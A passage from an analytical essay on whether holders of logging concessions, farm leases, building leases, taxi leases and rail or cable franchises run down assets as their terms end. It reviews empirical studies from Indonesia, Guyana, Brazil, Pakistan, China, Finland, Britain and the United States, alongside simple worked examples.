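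The ministry also licensed companies to clear forest completely for pulp and palm oil plantations. Timber from these clearances rose from 4.2 million cubic metres in 1994–95 to 10.1 million in 1997–98, about 40% of the legal supply. Some companies took the timber and never planted anything.

After the 1997 financial crisis, the World Bank pressed Indonesia to lengthen its logging contracts to 35 years, which would have matched the cutting cycle. It also pressed the government to bring in independent monitors, require performance bonds (deposits the government keeps if a company breaks the rules), and let companies sell their contracts.

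Barr thought the programme addressed the wrong problem. Indonesia's mills used about 61 million cubic metres of wood in 1997, while the government put the sustainable harvest at 25 million. With that much demand, he argued, tighter rules for concession holders would shift logging to plantation clearances and the illegal trade, estimated at 12 to 32 million cubic metres a year. Army and police units ran some of the illegal operations.

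In the mid-1990s plywood mills bought new lathes that could peel logs as thin as 15 centimetres, and several producers told Barr that this also gave them a reason to return to forest they had already logged. A permanent owner of the mill and the forest might have done the same, since young trees that had been worthless could now be sold.

### Short terms, weak policing and conversion

Short contracts, weak policing and conversion to plantations all damaged Indonesia's forests at the same time. A map of lost forest cannot show how much damage each did, but the three should leave different traces.

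| Cause | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Short term | Heavier damage under short rights than long ones in similar forest with the same officials, and more felling as the end date nears |
| Weak enforcement | Illegal felling under rights of every length, and outside concessions too |
| Conversion | Complete clearance, often after the loggers have left, where the land suits crops and has roads |

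Most statistical studies compare forest inside concessions with similar forest outside. Liu, Roopsind and Sohngen (2023) summarise several in *Overlapping extractive land use rights increases deforestation and forest degradation*. Concessions lost less forest than matched areas outside in Guatemala, where villages hold many of the concessions, and in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. In Cameroon the rate of loss was 1% lower. In Mexico, logging permits made no measurable difference on land that village communities already owned.

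The Kalimantan result depended on the concession staying in force, which fits Barr's account of what happened after handback. The land was legally a logging forest while a company held the concession, but the ministry could allocate the land to a plantation once the concession lapsed. A longer term might therefore have saved forest even if it didn't make the loggers more careful.

Researchers disagree about whether logging concessions protect forests in Central Africa. Karsenty (2016), in *The contemporary forest concessions in West and Central Africa*, describes one camp that regards industrial concessions as an indirect cause of deforestation. Another camp finds no link between selective logging and deforestation, and considers well-managed concessions a defence against farming. Both can be right about different places. Logging roads let farmers in, and a company loses its reason to close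 them in the last year of its concession, when it no longer expects to return for a second harvest.

A government can use these comparisons to decide whether to grant concessions at all, but not how long they should last, because the forest outside concessions has no holder and so no term to compare. Guatemala's village concessions run for 25 years, and a lower rate of forest loss there could come from the length of the term, the hope of renewal or the holders living nearby.

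### A simulated forest

A computer model can vary the length of a concession while holding everything else constant. The economists Marco Boscolo and Jeffrey Vincent built one from data on a lowland rainforest in Peninsular Malaysia. In *Promoting Better Logging Practices in Tropical Forests* (2000), they used it to test three standard recommendations: longer concessions, renewal that depends on how the company has logged, and performance bonds.

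The simulated company chooses between conventional logging and reduced-impact logging, which involves precautions such as planning the tracks for hauling logs and felling trees in a chosen direction. It also decides whether to obey the minimum diameter. Boscolo and Vincent's 1998 version for the World Bank has two settings. In one, the company returns to the same stand several decades later, and in the other it moves through a series of identical untouched stands, one a year. The model estimates the profits and the effects on stored carbon and biodiversity.

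Longer terms alone did not reduce the damage. Renewal conditions and performance bonds both had strong effects. *Responses of Timber Concessionaires to Selected Policy Instruments* (Othman and Ghani, 2003) summarises a finding from the early version that very short concessions, with renewal tied to visible performance, might work better than bonds. The minimum cutting diameter greatly reduced timber income and brought limited environmental gains.

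A simple example, separate from their model, shows why the length of the term matters so little. Suppose a block yields a profit of 100, and careful logging costs an extra 5 but raises the value of the second harvest, 35 years later, by 40. At 3% interest, that 40 is worth about 14 today, so careful logging pays. At 10% it is worth only 1.4. Above roughly 6%, the company would log carelessly even if it owned the forest for ever.

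Now suppose the company has a one-year permit, and next year's permit for a fresh block is also worth 100 in profit. At 10% interest, next year's profit is worth 91 today, so the company will log carefully if that raises its chance of renewal by at least 6 percentage points. At 25% it is worth 80, and the required increase is still about 6 points. The interest rate hardly matters because the reward arrives after one year instead of 35.

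The prospect of renewal does not secure compliance when following the rules costs too much. If compliance cost 85 instead of 5, a company facing 10% interest would comply only if doing so raised its chance of renewal by 94 percentage points. At 25%, even a guaranteed permit for next year would not be enough. This may partly explain why Walker and Smith, in a 1993 model cited by Othman and Ghani, found that short renewable permits did not secure compliance when discount rates were high. Compliance can be expensive. According to an investigation at Othman and Ghani's study site, following the road-building rules added 69% to total harvesting costs.

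A performance bond also brings the penalty forward, but it ties up the company's money. If inspectors catch one careless company in five, a company at 10% interest will pay the 5 for careful logging only if it would otherwise risk losing a deposit of about 28. At 25%, the deposit has to be about 31. Leaving the deposit with the government for a year without interest costs the company 2.5 in today's money at 10%. At 25% it costs more than 6, which is more than the cost of careful logging.

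Barr made a similar objection to the World Bank's plan for Indonesia, which called for a bond of 30% of a company's annual operating costs. He cited estimates that an average Indonesian concession earned $3.16 per cubic metre above a normal return before the 1997 crisis and $0.60 after it. He doubted that most holders could pay for a bond and higher timber charges and stay in business, and he expected those who could not to log more recklessly for as long as they were able. The estimates assumed discount rates of 15% before the crisis and 25% after, and at such rates a second harvest is worth almost nothing today.

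But a higher discount rate can either speed up or slow down the logging of untouched forest. *A note on high discount rates and depletion of primary forests* (1996) finds this in a model with a fixed concession period, imperfect government control, and separate stocks of untouched and regrown forest.

### Malaysian blocks, before and after logging

Othman and Ghani tried to test the simulation against real companies in the south of Terengganu, a state in Peninsular Malaysia, where some companies held long-term concessions and others had a licence for only a single block. Foresters had counted the trees before and after logging, so they could compare what the companies left behind. Othman and Ghani collected records for 40 blocks, but many files were missing, and the final comparisons use 17 blocks for the harvest and 15 for the damage.

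The long-term holders felled significantly fewer of the trees above the minimum diameter, as one would expect from companies that plan to return. But they did no less damage to the smaller trees, which would make up the next harvest. Othman and Ghani suggest that subcontracting explains this. Both kinds of company hired felling crews who were paid by the volume they cut and had no stake in the next harvest. None of the official closing reports recorded a penalty for damage to the remaining trees.

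The finding on damage is weak evidence that long terms make no difference. Nobody had counted the injured trees, so Othman and Ghani estimated the number partly by applying damage rates of 42% to 60% from earlier research to the trees still standing in each block. This method assumed the same rate for careful and careless companies, which would hide part of any difference between them. The long-term holders also worked under one-year licences for each block, which were meant to let forestry officials supervise them. Othman and Ghani think that companies free to set their own pace would cut the whole concession early.

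### Guyana's 25-year leases and two-year permits

Guyana allows a larger comparison of short and long logging rights under one government. In 2021 it had 17 leases of 25 years, each covering at least 24,281 hectares, and 536 two-year permits for smaller areas. The leases and the permits each covered a little over 2 million hectares in total. Logging rules are strict, illegal logging is low by tropical standards, and forest with no permit of any kind lost only 0.062% of its area a year to clearance and damage combined.

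Even the 25-year lease is too short for a second harvest. The rules allow a company to cut 0.33 cubic metres per hectare a year and no more than 20 in one cutting cycle, so a company that takes the full 20 has used up 60 years' allowance.

Liu and colleagues used satellite records that classify each 30-metre square of forest in every year from 1990 to 2020. In these records, deforestation means lasting conversion to other land, and degradation means temporary damage, for example from selective logging. They drew 80,000 squares at random from each type of land, then matched the squares under permit with squares in unallocated state forest that had a similar slope, height, climate and distance from roads, rivers, ports and settlements.

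On average, logging rights raised the odds of deforestation by 33.5% and of degradation by 8.9%. But long and short rights had opposite effects when Liu and colleagues analyzed them separately. The table shows their estimates for land without mining permits, converted into odds relative to unallocated forest.

| | Degradation, 1990–2020 | Deforestation, 1990–2020 | Deforestation before the current right began | Deforestation afterwards |
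|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25-year lease | 40% lower | 27% lower | 85% lower | 12% lower |
| Two-year permit | 30% higher | 63% higher | 75% higher | 22% higher |

The last two columns, which come from a separate estimate for 1990 to 2016, undermine the apparently strong support for longer terms in the first two. Land under 25-year leases was already losing far less forest than unallocated land before the leases began, and the leases raised the odds of deforestation almost sixfold from that low level. Land under two-year permits was losing more forest beforehand, and its odds of deforestation fell by 30% once the current permit started.

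Location probably explains much of the gap. Liu and colleagues note that the two-year permits lie closer to settlements, harbours and roads, where it is easier to get timber out. They also suggest that holders with little time may cut up to the legal limit. The before-and-after figures also have a weakness, because the researchers knew only when the current right began. A two-year permit probably replaced an earlier one on the same ground, so some of the "before" years were probably logging years too.

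Mining did far more harm than either kind of logging right. Guyana's mining agency can license gold mining on land that the forestry agency has already leased for timber. Where this happened, 25-year leases had 130% higher odds of deforestation than unallocated forest, instead of 27% lower. Miners clear land themselves, so the increase does not necessarily mean that loggers became careless. But a logging company cannot count on its young trees surviving if miners are working in its forest, however long its lease.

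### When the cutting cycle is too short

The case for longer terms assumes that a forest logged by the rules will have recovered by the end of the cutting cycle. Sist and colleagues tested this for Brazil, which created a system of long-term concessions in 2006, partly to reduce illegal logging. They modeled how fast the volume of large trees recovers after logging, calibrating the model with data from 3,500 hectares of Amazon forest plots, some followed for up to 30 years after a harvest.

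The 27 scenarios combined three harvest sizes (10, 20 and 30 cubic metres per hectare), three cutting cycles (20, 35 and 60 years) and three assumptions about how much of the large-tree volume belongs to species that companies can sell (20%, 50% and 90%). Each run covered 1,000 years. The table shows the median time, over 100 runs, that the harvest could continue at the same size.

| Share of timber volume that companies can sell | 20 m³ per hectare every 35 years | 10 m³ per hectare every 60 years |
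|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35 years | 60 years |
| 50% | 70 years | 540 years |
| 90% | 175 years | more than 1,000 years |

The top row of the middle column is close to current practice. In that scenario, the forest cannot supply a second harvest of the same size 35 years after the first. Only the scenario in the bottom right corner came close to a constant harvest from a constant stock. It needs half the harvest, a far longer wait between harvests and a market for many species that sawmills now ignore. A press release from the French research centre CIRAD, *Sustainability of Brazilian forest concessions* (2024), gives the cycle as 65 years, but the study modelled 60.

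Slow regrowth further weakens the case for longer terms. Sist and colleagues cite research showing that logged forests regain at best half their timber within the legal cutting cycle. A second harvest half the size gives a company half as much reason to protect it, and at high interest rates even a full second harvest gives very little reason. A holder can also obey every rule and still leave a forest with no second harvest, so this exhaustion is not run-down in the usual sense.

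A government could lengthen the cutting cycle and make renewal depend on it, but concession holders would harvest much less timber. The sustainable scenario yields about 159,000 cubic metres a year from Brazil's existing concessions, compared with 473,000 during the first cycle under the current rules. The remaining harvest would also compete with illegal timber, which CIRAD reports made up about 44% of timber production in the state of Pará in 2015 and 2016.

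### Does felling speed up in the last years?

None of these studies measures felling year by year as a concession approaches its end, so the rush in the 20-year example remains a prediction. The closest evidence is Repetto's report that Indonesian companies made early second cuts before their concessions expired, which he blamed on cheap timber as well as short terms.

Barr's national figures show no surge. The official harvest from Indonesian concessions fell from 24 million cubic metres in 1990–91 to 15 million in 1996–97, when many concessions were closing. A rush in the last years of each contract could easily go unseen in the national total, because some companies would be speeding up while others had already stopped. Official figures would also miss much of it, since a company exceeding its annual limit has good reason not to report the extra logs. Some analysts think companies took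 about twice the recorded volume over the life of the system.

Guyana may offer a better test. Some 25-year leases there began in 1990 and ended in 2015 without renewal, and satellites recorded the state of the forest every year in between. Liu and colleagues had lease boundaries only for 2016, after those leases had ended. A researcher with the older boundaries could compare felling in the last five years of the expired leases with felling in the same years on leases that continued.

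## Whether tenants run down land, buildings and vehicles as a lease ends

In Guyana, the forests under long and short rights were in different places, which could explain much of the gap between them. Farms allow a cleaner comparison because a farmer often owns one field and rents the next, and brings the same skill, animals and savings to both. If the rented field gets less care, the farmer's character or poverty cannot explain the difference.

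However, most of these studies compare renting with owning, and very few look at whether tenants run down the asset in the last year of a lease.

### One farmer, two fields

Manure is useful for testing whether tenants run down land because its effects last. In field trials in India, cattle manure kept raising grain yields for at least three years, and its effect in the later seasons averaged 50% to 63% of its effect in the first. Chemical fertiliser leaches out of the soil within a season or so.

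Suppose a load of manure adds 100 to the value of this year's harvest and 55 to each of the next two. Ignoring interest, an owner will spread it if the work costs less than 210. A tenant who is sure to leave after this year's harvest will spread it only if the work costs less than 100. If the tenant has an even chance of renewal each year, the limit is about 141.

*Incomplete Contracts and Investment* (Jacoby and Mansuri, 2002) tests this in rural Pakistan, where landlords prefer leases of a season or a year but usually renew them. The survey included 477 plots farmed by 185 households, each of which farmed both owned and rented plots.

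| Average per acre | Owned plots | Rented plots |
|---|---|---|
| Manure | 1,388 kg | 714 kg |
| Share of plots that got any manure | 46% | 27% |
| Nitrogen fertiliser | 43 kg | 42 kg |
| Phosphate fertiliser | 17 kg | 16 kg |

The same farmers gave their rented land half as much manure as their own land, but almost as much chemical fertiliser. Carelessness with other people's land presumably doesn't explain the difference, because careless tenants would have skimped on both.

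Landowners might rent out their worst fields, where manure could be less worthwhile. Jacoby and Mansuri therefore allowed for soil type, slope, irrigation and plot value. They also used the size of the owner's total holdings to predict which plots would be rented out, since a large landowner lets land for reasons that have little to do with the soil in one field. The gap hardly changed after these adjustments.

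Many of the tenants were sharecroppers, who pay the landlord a share of the harvest and so have less reason to work hard on any task. But tenants on a fixed rent, who keep everything they grow, used about as little manure as sharecroppers did (730 kg an acre against 702). In the published version of the study, *Land Tenancy and Non-Contractible Investment in Rural Pakistan* (2008), Jacoby and Mansuri found that even tenants who had paid the whole rent in advance invested less than owners. The most likely explanation is therefore that tenants feared losing the land.

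Tenants who had been on a plot for longer also used more manure, but no more chemical fertiliser. Among 127 landlords who each let at least two plots, the landlord's identity accounted for 74% of the variation in how long tenancies had lasted. Jacoby and Mansuri concluded that landlords with a reputation for keeping their tenants get better care of their land. This is close to Costello and Kaffine's result that a one-year fishing permit can protect a fish stock if the holder is confident enough of renewal.

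Jacoby and Mansuri estimated that turning a rented plot into an owned one would raise yields of the main crops by only about 1% in the first year and 2% to 2.5% in total. They counted only the yield lost because tenants use less manure, and tenants may neglect other things too.

### Plots that a village can take back

In China in the 1990s, villages owned most farmland, and their leaders periodically moved plots from some households to others. Farmers rarely knew when this would happen. Jacoby, Li and Rozelle (2002), in *Hazards of Expropriation*, used a 1995 survey of 727 farm households in 31 north-eastern villages to estimate each household's yearly risk of losing a plot. They compared this risk with the farmer's use of organic fertiliser, a mixture of manure, dredged soil and plant waste that improves the soil for four or five years.

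A 10% higher risk was associated with about 4% less use of organic fertiliser. It made no measurable difference to the use of nitrogen or phosphate, the time farmers spent levelling land and clearing ditches, or how often they rotated crops. Most of the variation in risk was between villages, so some unmeasured feature of the villages could explain the result. The effect remained after accounting for differences in wealth, livestock, labour and soil fertility.

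This survey also offers rare evidence on known end dates. Farmers said they knew the expiry date for 303 of 961 plots, and for 164 of these the date fell after the survey year. Farmers used more organic fertiliser on the 89 plots they expected to keep until at least 2000 than on others, and the general risk of reallocation had less effect there. When Jacoby and colleagues included the plots due to expire between 1996 and 1999, the difference faded. Since the fertiliser works for four or five years, this is roughly what one would expect if farmers stopped investing once the remaining term was shorter than the life of the investment. But even the effect on the 89 plots only approached statistical significance, so this is at most a hint of end-of-term behaviour.

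According to the same study, a guarantee of 15 or 30 years would have raised the value of a typical plot by less than 1%, because organic fertiliser adds little to the harvest. The estimate excludes a farmer's incentive to use up the soil as the guaranteed term runs out, because the resulting loss would be too far in the future to make much difference to the plot's value today.

*Reallocating wealth?* (Leight, 2013) found much greater harm from the same Chinese system. Leight used past reallocations to predict the current risk of losing a plot, and found that a higher risk cut farm inputs and production by around one standard deviation, a very large effect. The two studies may disagree partly because Leight measured inputs and output in general, while the earlier estimate valued only the extra organic fertiliser. Both studies cover insecurity throughout a farmer's time on the land, and neither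 follows plots through their final season.

### Lime on Finnish leases

In Finland, the share of farmland under lease rose from 18% in 1994 to 33% in 2004. Finnish soils are naturally acid, and farmers spread crushed lime every five to ten years to keep yields up. A laboratory can measure each field's soil pH, which is lower in more acid soil.

In *Land leasing, land degradation and agricultural productivity in Finland*, Myyrä (2009) compares soil pH on owned and rented land across 638 parcels. In the south, the average pH was 6.2 on owned parcels and 6.0 on rented ones. In the north, the averages were 6.0 and 5.8. The figures allow for parcel size and distance from the farm, because farmers take better care of large fields close to home.

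In *Land Improvements under Land Tenure Insecurity*, Myyrä and Pietola (2005) report that pH falls by about 0.015 a year without lime and rises by about 0.049 for each tonne of lime per hectare. A gap of 0.2 would therefore take about thirteen years without liming to develop, and about four tonnes of lime per hectare to close. Finnish leases last six years on average, so one tenant is unlikely to have caused all of it. Either several tenants in a row skipped the lime, or some owners had already stopped liming before they gave up farming and let the land.

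Myyrä and Pietola also calculated when liming is profitable for a barley grower. A farmer who is sure of keeping the land will lime when the pH drops to about 5.5. A tenant with no hope of renewal will lime only if the pH at the start is below 5.2 on a ten-year lease, or below 5.1 on a five-year lease. When renewal is unlikely, liming makes sense only in the first year, so in this model the neglect begins with most of the lease still to run. After several successive leases of this kind, yields settle 4% to 8% below those on land the farmer is sure of keeping.

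Phosphorus fertiliser use falls more sharply in the final years, though again only in a simulation. In Myyrä's model, which is based on field trials and prices, a farmer with secure tenure applies 18 kg per hectare each year. A tenant on a five-year lease with a 60% chance of renewal applies 10 or 11 kg until the third year before the lease expires, and then 8 or 9 kg. A tenant who is certain to leave cuts down towards 2 kg. In the actual soil samples, phosphorus was only slightly lower on rented land. The evidence for this was stronger in the north than in the south, where pig farmers rent land partly to spread their manure.

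Finnish law forbids farm leases of more than ten years. The rule dates from the time of the Russian Revolution, when Finland freed its tenant farmers from large landowners and wanted to prevent the old system from returning.

### What Sicilian landlords feared

Landlords who expect tenants to run land down will probably try to prevent it in the lease. *On the Structure of Tenancy Contracts* (Bandiera, 1999) covers 705 leases that notaries in the Sicilian district of Siracusa drew up between 1870 and 1880. The leases lasted from one to ten years, most of them either one year or four.

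Landlords offered one-year leases for about 60% of wheat and barley fields, but for only 8% of land with trees and 3% of vineyards and citrus groves. Trees made a longer lease more likely even when Bandiera compared leases from the same town and year, although the difference shrank from 40 percentage points to 14.

The reason is how much damage a departing tenant could do without the landlord noticing. Wheat fields needed an occasional fallow year, and anyone could see whether they got one. Vines and citrus needed careful pruning and well-timed fertiliser, and later harvests depended on both. The quickest way to harvest olives was to shake the tree until all the fruit fell. This also destroyed many of the buds for the next year's crop, but a tenant on his last harvest would not bear that loss.

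Tenants could sell firewood, which gave them a reason to prune too hard, so leases usually gave the pruned wood to the landlord. Leases that excluded the trees on a wheat plot listed their number and position, so that the tenant could not fell any unnoticed. Some landlords hired their own pruners.

This evidence shows which tenants landlords worried about, but the leases do not record how tenants behaved at any point. Landlords also had reasons to keep leases short. Bandiera found that the poorest tenants were less likely to get a long lease, perhaps because the threat of eviction was the landlord's best way to make them work.

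### Handshake leases in North America

Many American farm leases are informal and last a year, which suggests that short leases do not generally ruin land. Allen and Lueck (1991), in *The Back-Forty on a Handshake*, explained such simple leases by the value of a good reputation and by how little costly equipment a tenant has to fix to the land. A tenant who owns the tractor and plants a new crop each spring has little unrecovered investment in the land when moving out. A tenant who abuses one field may also struggle to rent others, because the neighbours who see the damage own the fields the tenant hopes to rent next.

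Canadian farmers work in much the same way. The agricultural economist Weersink told a parliamentary committee in May 2017 that the vast majority of land rental contracts were "simple handshake agreements", and that a tenant who did something unfavourable on the land would have trouble finding more land to rent, according to openparliament.ca (2017). Pigou doubted the effect of reputation because of the long gaps between contracts, but a farmer who rents from several neighbours and renews every year has to secure contracts far more often.

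Evidence on soil erosion gives this view some support. Myyrä cites a 1980 study by Lee that used 70,000 sampling units to compare erosion on American farmland under different kinds of tenure, and found no significant connection between tenure and erosion. However, reputation should protect land best against damage that neighbours can see, such as gullies, and they cannot see that a field has received too little manure. This may be why Lee's results look so different from those in Pakistan.

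The landlord can also make the investments that take a long time to pay off. *Contract Duration and the Division of Labor in Agricultural Land Leases* (2005) examines private grazing leases on the Southern Great Plains and finds broad support for a model in which the owner's contribution makes up for the tenant's weak incentive to pay for long-lasting inputs. This requires an owner who takes an interest in the land. Myyrä found that Finnish owners did not lime the land their tenants had left unlimed, and many had inherited land without knowing much about farming.

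Some of these short leases also continue past their agreed end date. Iowa Farm Bureau explains that in Iowa, tenancies of forty acres or more do so unless someone gives notice, which gives the tenant a rolling right much like the one Repetto proposed for loggers. NDFB, North Dakota's farm bureau, warns that handshake deals can end in expensive disputes when the two sides remember them differently.

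### Paying the tenant who leaves

In England, the Agricultural Holdings Act of 1875 entitled departing tenants to compensation for improvements they had made. It sorted improvements into three classes by how long they were supposed to last, with twenty years for drains and buildings, seven for liming and similar treatments, and two for bought-in manure and animal feed. A tenant who left before that period ended could claim the money spent, less a proportion for each year that had passed.

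The rule would have cut the tenant's cost considerably in the Finnish example. Four tonnes of lime cost about €134 a hectare at Myyrä and Pietola's prices. A tenant who spread it two years before leaving would get back five-sevenths, or €96, and would pay €38 for two years of better crops. The fixed schedule is crude because it assumes the lime lasts seven years, while by Myyrä and Pietola's figures the effect of four tonnes lasts about thirteen. It also compensates tenants for liming fields that did not need it, which is the waste Pigou warned about.

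The 1883 Act changed the basis of compensation to the improvement's value to an incoming tenant. Tenants could claim for lime and manure without permission or notice, but they had to notify the landlord before draining and get the landlord's consent for buildings. Paying for value avoided that waste but made the valuer's job harder, because he had to judge the state of the soil instead of reading a bill.

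Working out how much to compensate a departing tenant is easy for lime today, since a soil test before and after the lease would settle most arguments. Manure is harder. Jacoby and Mansuri chose to study it because nobody can easily verify afterwards how much a farmer spread or how well, and the weather also affects the harvest, which makes the effect of manure hard to see. Compensation therefore works best for improvements that the landlord could have ordered or paid for anyway, and worst for careful daily work on the land.

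### The last years of London leases

Much of Victorian London stood on land whose owners had let it for a long term, often 99 years, to someone who built houses on it. When the lease ended, the houses went to the landowner. By the 1880s many of these leases were close to expiry, and middlemen were buying up the last few years and letting the houses room by room to poor families. People called these middlemen house farmers or house knackers, a knacker being someone who bought worn-out horses for slaughter.

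A middleman with six years left on the lease had little to gain from a new roof that would last thirty, and families who could not find anywhere else would pay the rent even if the old roof leaked.

The Royal Commission on the Housing of the Working Classes, which reported in 1885, heard much evidence about these middlemen, particularly in Clerkenwell, just north of the City. Leases generally required the holder to keep the house in repair, but landowners often failed to enforce this. Some of the middlemen sat on the vestry, the local council responsible for sanitary inspection. In a supplementary report, a group of commissioners blamed building leases for the decay of houses towards the end of the term and argued that leaseholders should have the right to buy the land.

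Unlike the farm studies, this evidence is about the closing years of a lease. But it is testimony, and the commission did not compare the houses with similar ones that landlords owned outright. Rooms were so scarce that an outright owner could also have rented out a neglected house. Overcrowding also wears out a building faster, whoever owns it.

Reputation failed because a respectable leaseholder who cared what the landowner thought could sell the last five years of the lease to somebody who did not. The farmers in Weersink's account cannot escape their reputations this way, because the landlord deals with them personally and will remember.

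### The duty to repair before leaving

English commercial leases still usually require the tenant to keep the building in repair and return it in that condition. If the tenant doesn't, the landlord can claim damages, which surveyors call dilapidations. In the pump example from the start, a tenant with two years left would make the repair if they expected to be charged more than 49 for leaving the pump broken. A bill for the full cost of 100 would be more than enough if the tenant expected to pay it. But if the landlord had only a 40% chance of noticing and collecting, the expected charge would be 40, and the tenant would leave the pump broken.

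The law limits the claim in several ways:

- Under the Landlord and Tenant Act 1927, damages cannot exceed the fall in the value of the landlord's interest. A landlord who is about to demolish the building gets nothing for its leaking roof.
- The courts judge good repair by the age, character and location of the building, a test the Court of Appeal set out in *Proudfoot v Hart* (1890). A tenant does not have to hand back an old house as a new one.
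- Under an Act of 1938, a landlord may need a court's permission to sue over repairs while three years or more remain on a lease granted for seven or more. In practice many disputes wait until the end, when the damage is done.

The first two limits follow the permanent-owner test quite closely, since a sensible owner would not repair a roof a month before demolishing the house. The third makes it harder to stop neglect early. None of them helps if the tenant is a company with no money left at the end of the lease.

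Tenants of homes have fewer duties. In England, the landlord must repair the structure and exterior of a home let for less than seven years, so the tenant has little to run down apart from the interior. Deposits on most private lettings cannot exceed five weeks' rent, which is usually enough to pay for a stained carpet but not for a kitchen ruined by a leak the tenant never reported.

### Leased taxis

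Vehicle leases raise the same problem over shorter periods. In *Moral Hazard in Leasing Contracts* (2010), the economist Henry Schneider compared New York taxi drivers who owned their cabs with those who leased them, often for a single twelve-hour shift. Drivers who leased had more accidents and traffic violations, and Schneider attributed part of the difference to the lease itself. The rest reflects which drivers lease, since careful drivers who plan to stay in the trade are more likely to buy a cab.

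This compares renting with owning, and does not follow a driver towards the end of a lease. That distinction matters little for a driver on a one-shift lease, which is always within hours of ending. Accidents are also an imperfect measure of run-down, because a crash can injure the driver and cost a day's fares, so even a driver with no stake in the car has good reason to avoid one. That driver loses nothing by braking hard or skipping an oil change, so one would expect a larger gap between renters and owners there.

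Owners have more ways to limit run-down on longer vehicle leases. A car lease usually sets a mileage limit and charges for excess wear on return, which gives the driver a reason to look after whatever an inspector will see. Aircraft lessors can also collect money for future overhauls during the lease. A useful test of run-down would compare service records for identical cars with one month and twelve months left on the lease, then follow the cars whose drivers had already decided to buy them when it ended.

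## Whether the hope of re-award keeps railway and cable operators investing

British train operators leased their trains, and from the mid-1990s most held franchises of only seven years. In Affuso and Newbery's data, operators on shorter contracts ordered more new trains, even though the trains would outlast those contracts. This finding makes their study the main evidence that the hope of re-award keeps operators investing.

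### Twenty-five operators over three years

When the government privatised British Rail, the state railway, it divided passenger services into 25 franchises. Affuso and Newbery followed all 25 operators from their first day until February 2000, which gave them 72 to 74 yearly observations. The contracts ran for five to fifteen years and averaged nine.

One study examined "spontaneous" investment, meaning new trains that an operator ordered beyond what its contract required. These orders averaged £3.7 million per operator per year. The study then estimated how this amount varied with contract length. Different versions of the estimate allowed for passenger numbers, profits, the age of the trains and the investment each operator had already promised.

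In the first version, each extra day of contract was associated with £5,300 less investment a year, or about £1.9 million less for each extra year of contract.

| How they measured extra investment | Change for each extra year of contract | Average operator |
|---|---|---|
| £ million a year, first version | −1.9 | 3.7 |
| £ million a year, second and third versions | −6.6 and −6.2 | 3.7 |
| £ per mile that trains ran, their preferred measure | about −0.04 | 0.20 |

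To support their view that the hope of re-award encouraged investment, Affuso and Newbery point out that the regulator had publicly threatened operators with fines and non-renewal and made clear that it wanted them to invest. By the preferred measure, operators owned by bus companies also invested more, perhaps because they felt better placed to win the next auction.

### Did they invest more as the end approached?

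The data stop too early to show whether the hope of re-award keeps railway and cable operators investing. Even the operator closest to its end date had 927 days left, about two and a half years. A study of Erawan that stopped that long before the handover would have missed nearly all of Chevron's cut in drilling.

Affuso and Newbery therefore compared short contracts with long ones and could not compare a contract's middle years with its last. One version of their estimate included the number of days left in the contract, but they did not mark the result as significant. Investment also did not rise significantly from one calendar year to the next.

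The longer franchises also came with more investment obligations, while the seven-year ones generally had none. An operator that had promised a new fleet to win a 15-year contract had less need to order more trains voluntarily. Affuso and Newbery allowed for promised investment and found some evidence that it replaced voluntary investment. But with only 25 operators, it is hard to separate the effect of a long contract from the effect of the promised investment.

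The size of the effect is doubtful too. One operator ordered £120 million of trains in a single year, more than 40% of all the extra investment in the data. Taken literally, the first estimate implies that an operator with a 15-year contract spent about £15 million a year less than one with a seven-year contract. That difference is four times the average operator's annual spending. The pattern does not come only from the biggest orders, though, because the results were very similar when all that was recorded was whether an operator had invested at all.

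The regulator's offers give some support to the re-award explanation. In 1999 the Strategic Rail Authority, which was taking over franchising, said it would renegotiate contracts due to expire within five years in return for "solid commitments to invest". It was willing to offer new contracts of 15 to 20 years. An operator with four years left could therefore hope for a much longer contract soon, which might explain why short contracts mattered so long before they ended. But an operator planning to bargain might also have held back orders to promise them in the negotiations.

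Affuso and Newbery concluded that Britain did not need longer contracts to get more investment. But if operators were investing to win another 15 or 20 years, the prospect of a long contract was part of their motive.

### The companies that owned the trains

A train lasts 30 years or more, so an operator that bought one in year five of a seven-year franchise would depend on the next operator to buy it at a fair price. The government avoided this by creating three rolling-stock leasing companies, Angel, Eversholt and Porterbrook, to own the trains and lease them to whoever held the franchise.

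Suppose a new train costs 100, lasts 30 years and brings in 10 a year after running costs. If an operator had to buy the train with two years left on its contract, and could not sell it on, it would get back only about 19 at a 5% discount rate. If the next contract was worth 393, as in the earlier example, the train would have to raise the operator's chance of winning it by 21 percentage points to justify the purchase. A leasing company could recover its costs by charging about 6.5 a year for 30 years. At that rent the operator would gain 3.5 a year, so it would order the train even if it were certain to lose the next contract.

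Leasing also makes it cheap for an operator to impress the regulator. A train that brings in only 5 a year would lose the operator about 3 over two years, so the operator would order it if this raised its chance of re-award by even one percentage point. Over its whole life the train would earn about 77 and cost 100, so a permanent owner would not buy it. Some of the extra investment on short contracts may therefore have been wasteful.

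But the leasing companies did not accept every risk. Great North Eastern Railway, which ran trains from London to Scotland, wanted new high-speed trains that would have been hard to use elsewhere. It could not agree leases for them because its franchise lasted only seven years. In 1994 only 8% of Britain's electric vehicles could run on both of the country's power systems, which left many trains with few possible users. By 2000 operators were ordering more flexible designs, which probably reduced the leasing companies' risk.

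The leasing companies did not end the shortage of new trains. The rail regulator estimated that replacing old trains would cost £250 million a year. All 25 operators together ordered an average of about £93 million beyond what their contracts required.

### American cable companies at renewal

American cable television offers a larger set of contracts that had reached renewal. Zupan (1989), in *Cable Franchise Renewals*, tested whether cable companies exploited their position when cities renewed their franchises. If a city had no realistic alternative to its operator, the operator would be expected to demand better terms at renewal than a company bidding for a new franchise could get. Zupan compared a sample of recent renewals with first-time awards and found no significant difference in the price of basic service or the price per channel.

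Zupan also compared contracts before and after renewal and found that the old ones gave cities significantly worse terms on prices, channel capacity, community channels and the fees companies paid. This suggests that cable service often lagged behind what a new contract would have required. The lag is weak evidence of run-down, because most cable equipment lasted 10 to 15 years and a permanent owner might have waited just as long to replace it. But it is also little evidence that companies invest ahead of renewal, since a company could promise the improvements in the new contract and build them later.

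*Firm Behavior in Franchise Monopoly Markets* (Prager, 1990) used a survey of local officials across the continental United States to examine whether companies kept the promises they had made to win franchises. Companies broke some of them, but the problem was not severe. Concern for their reputation seemed to restrain them, whereas price regulation seemed to make their conduct worse. The study covers behaviour after an award, so it cannot show whether companies maintained their networks in the final years. Zupan's comparison of contract terms cannot show this either.

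The cable evidence is also limited because cities almost never replaced companies at renewal, so the companies had little reason to fear losing their franchises. A 1984 federal law made it even harder for a city to refuse renewal, because the city had to show that the company had violated the franchise agreement and give the company a chance to correct the violation.

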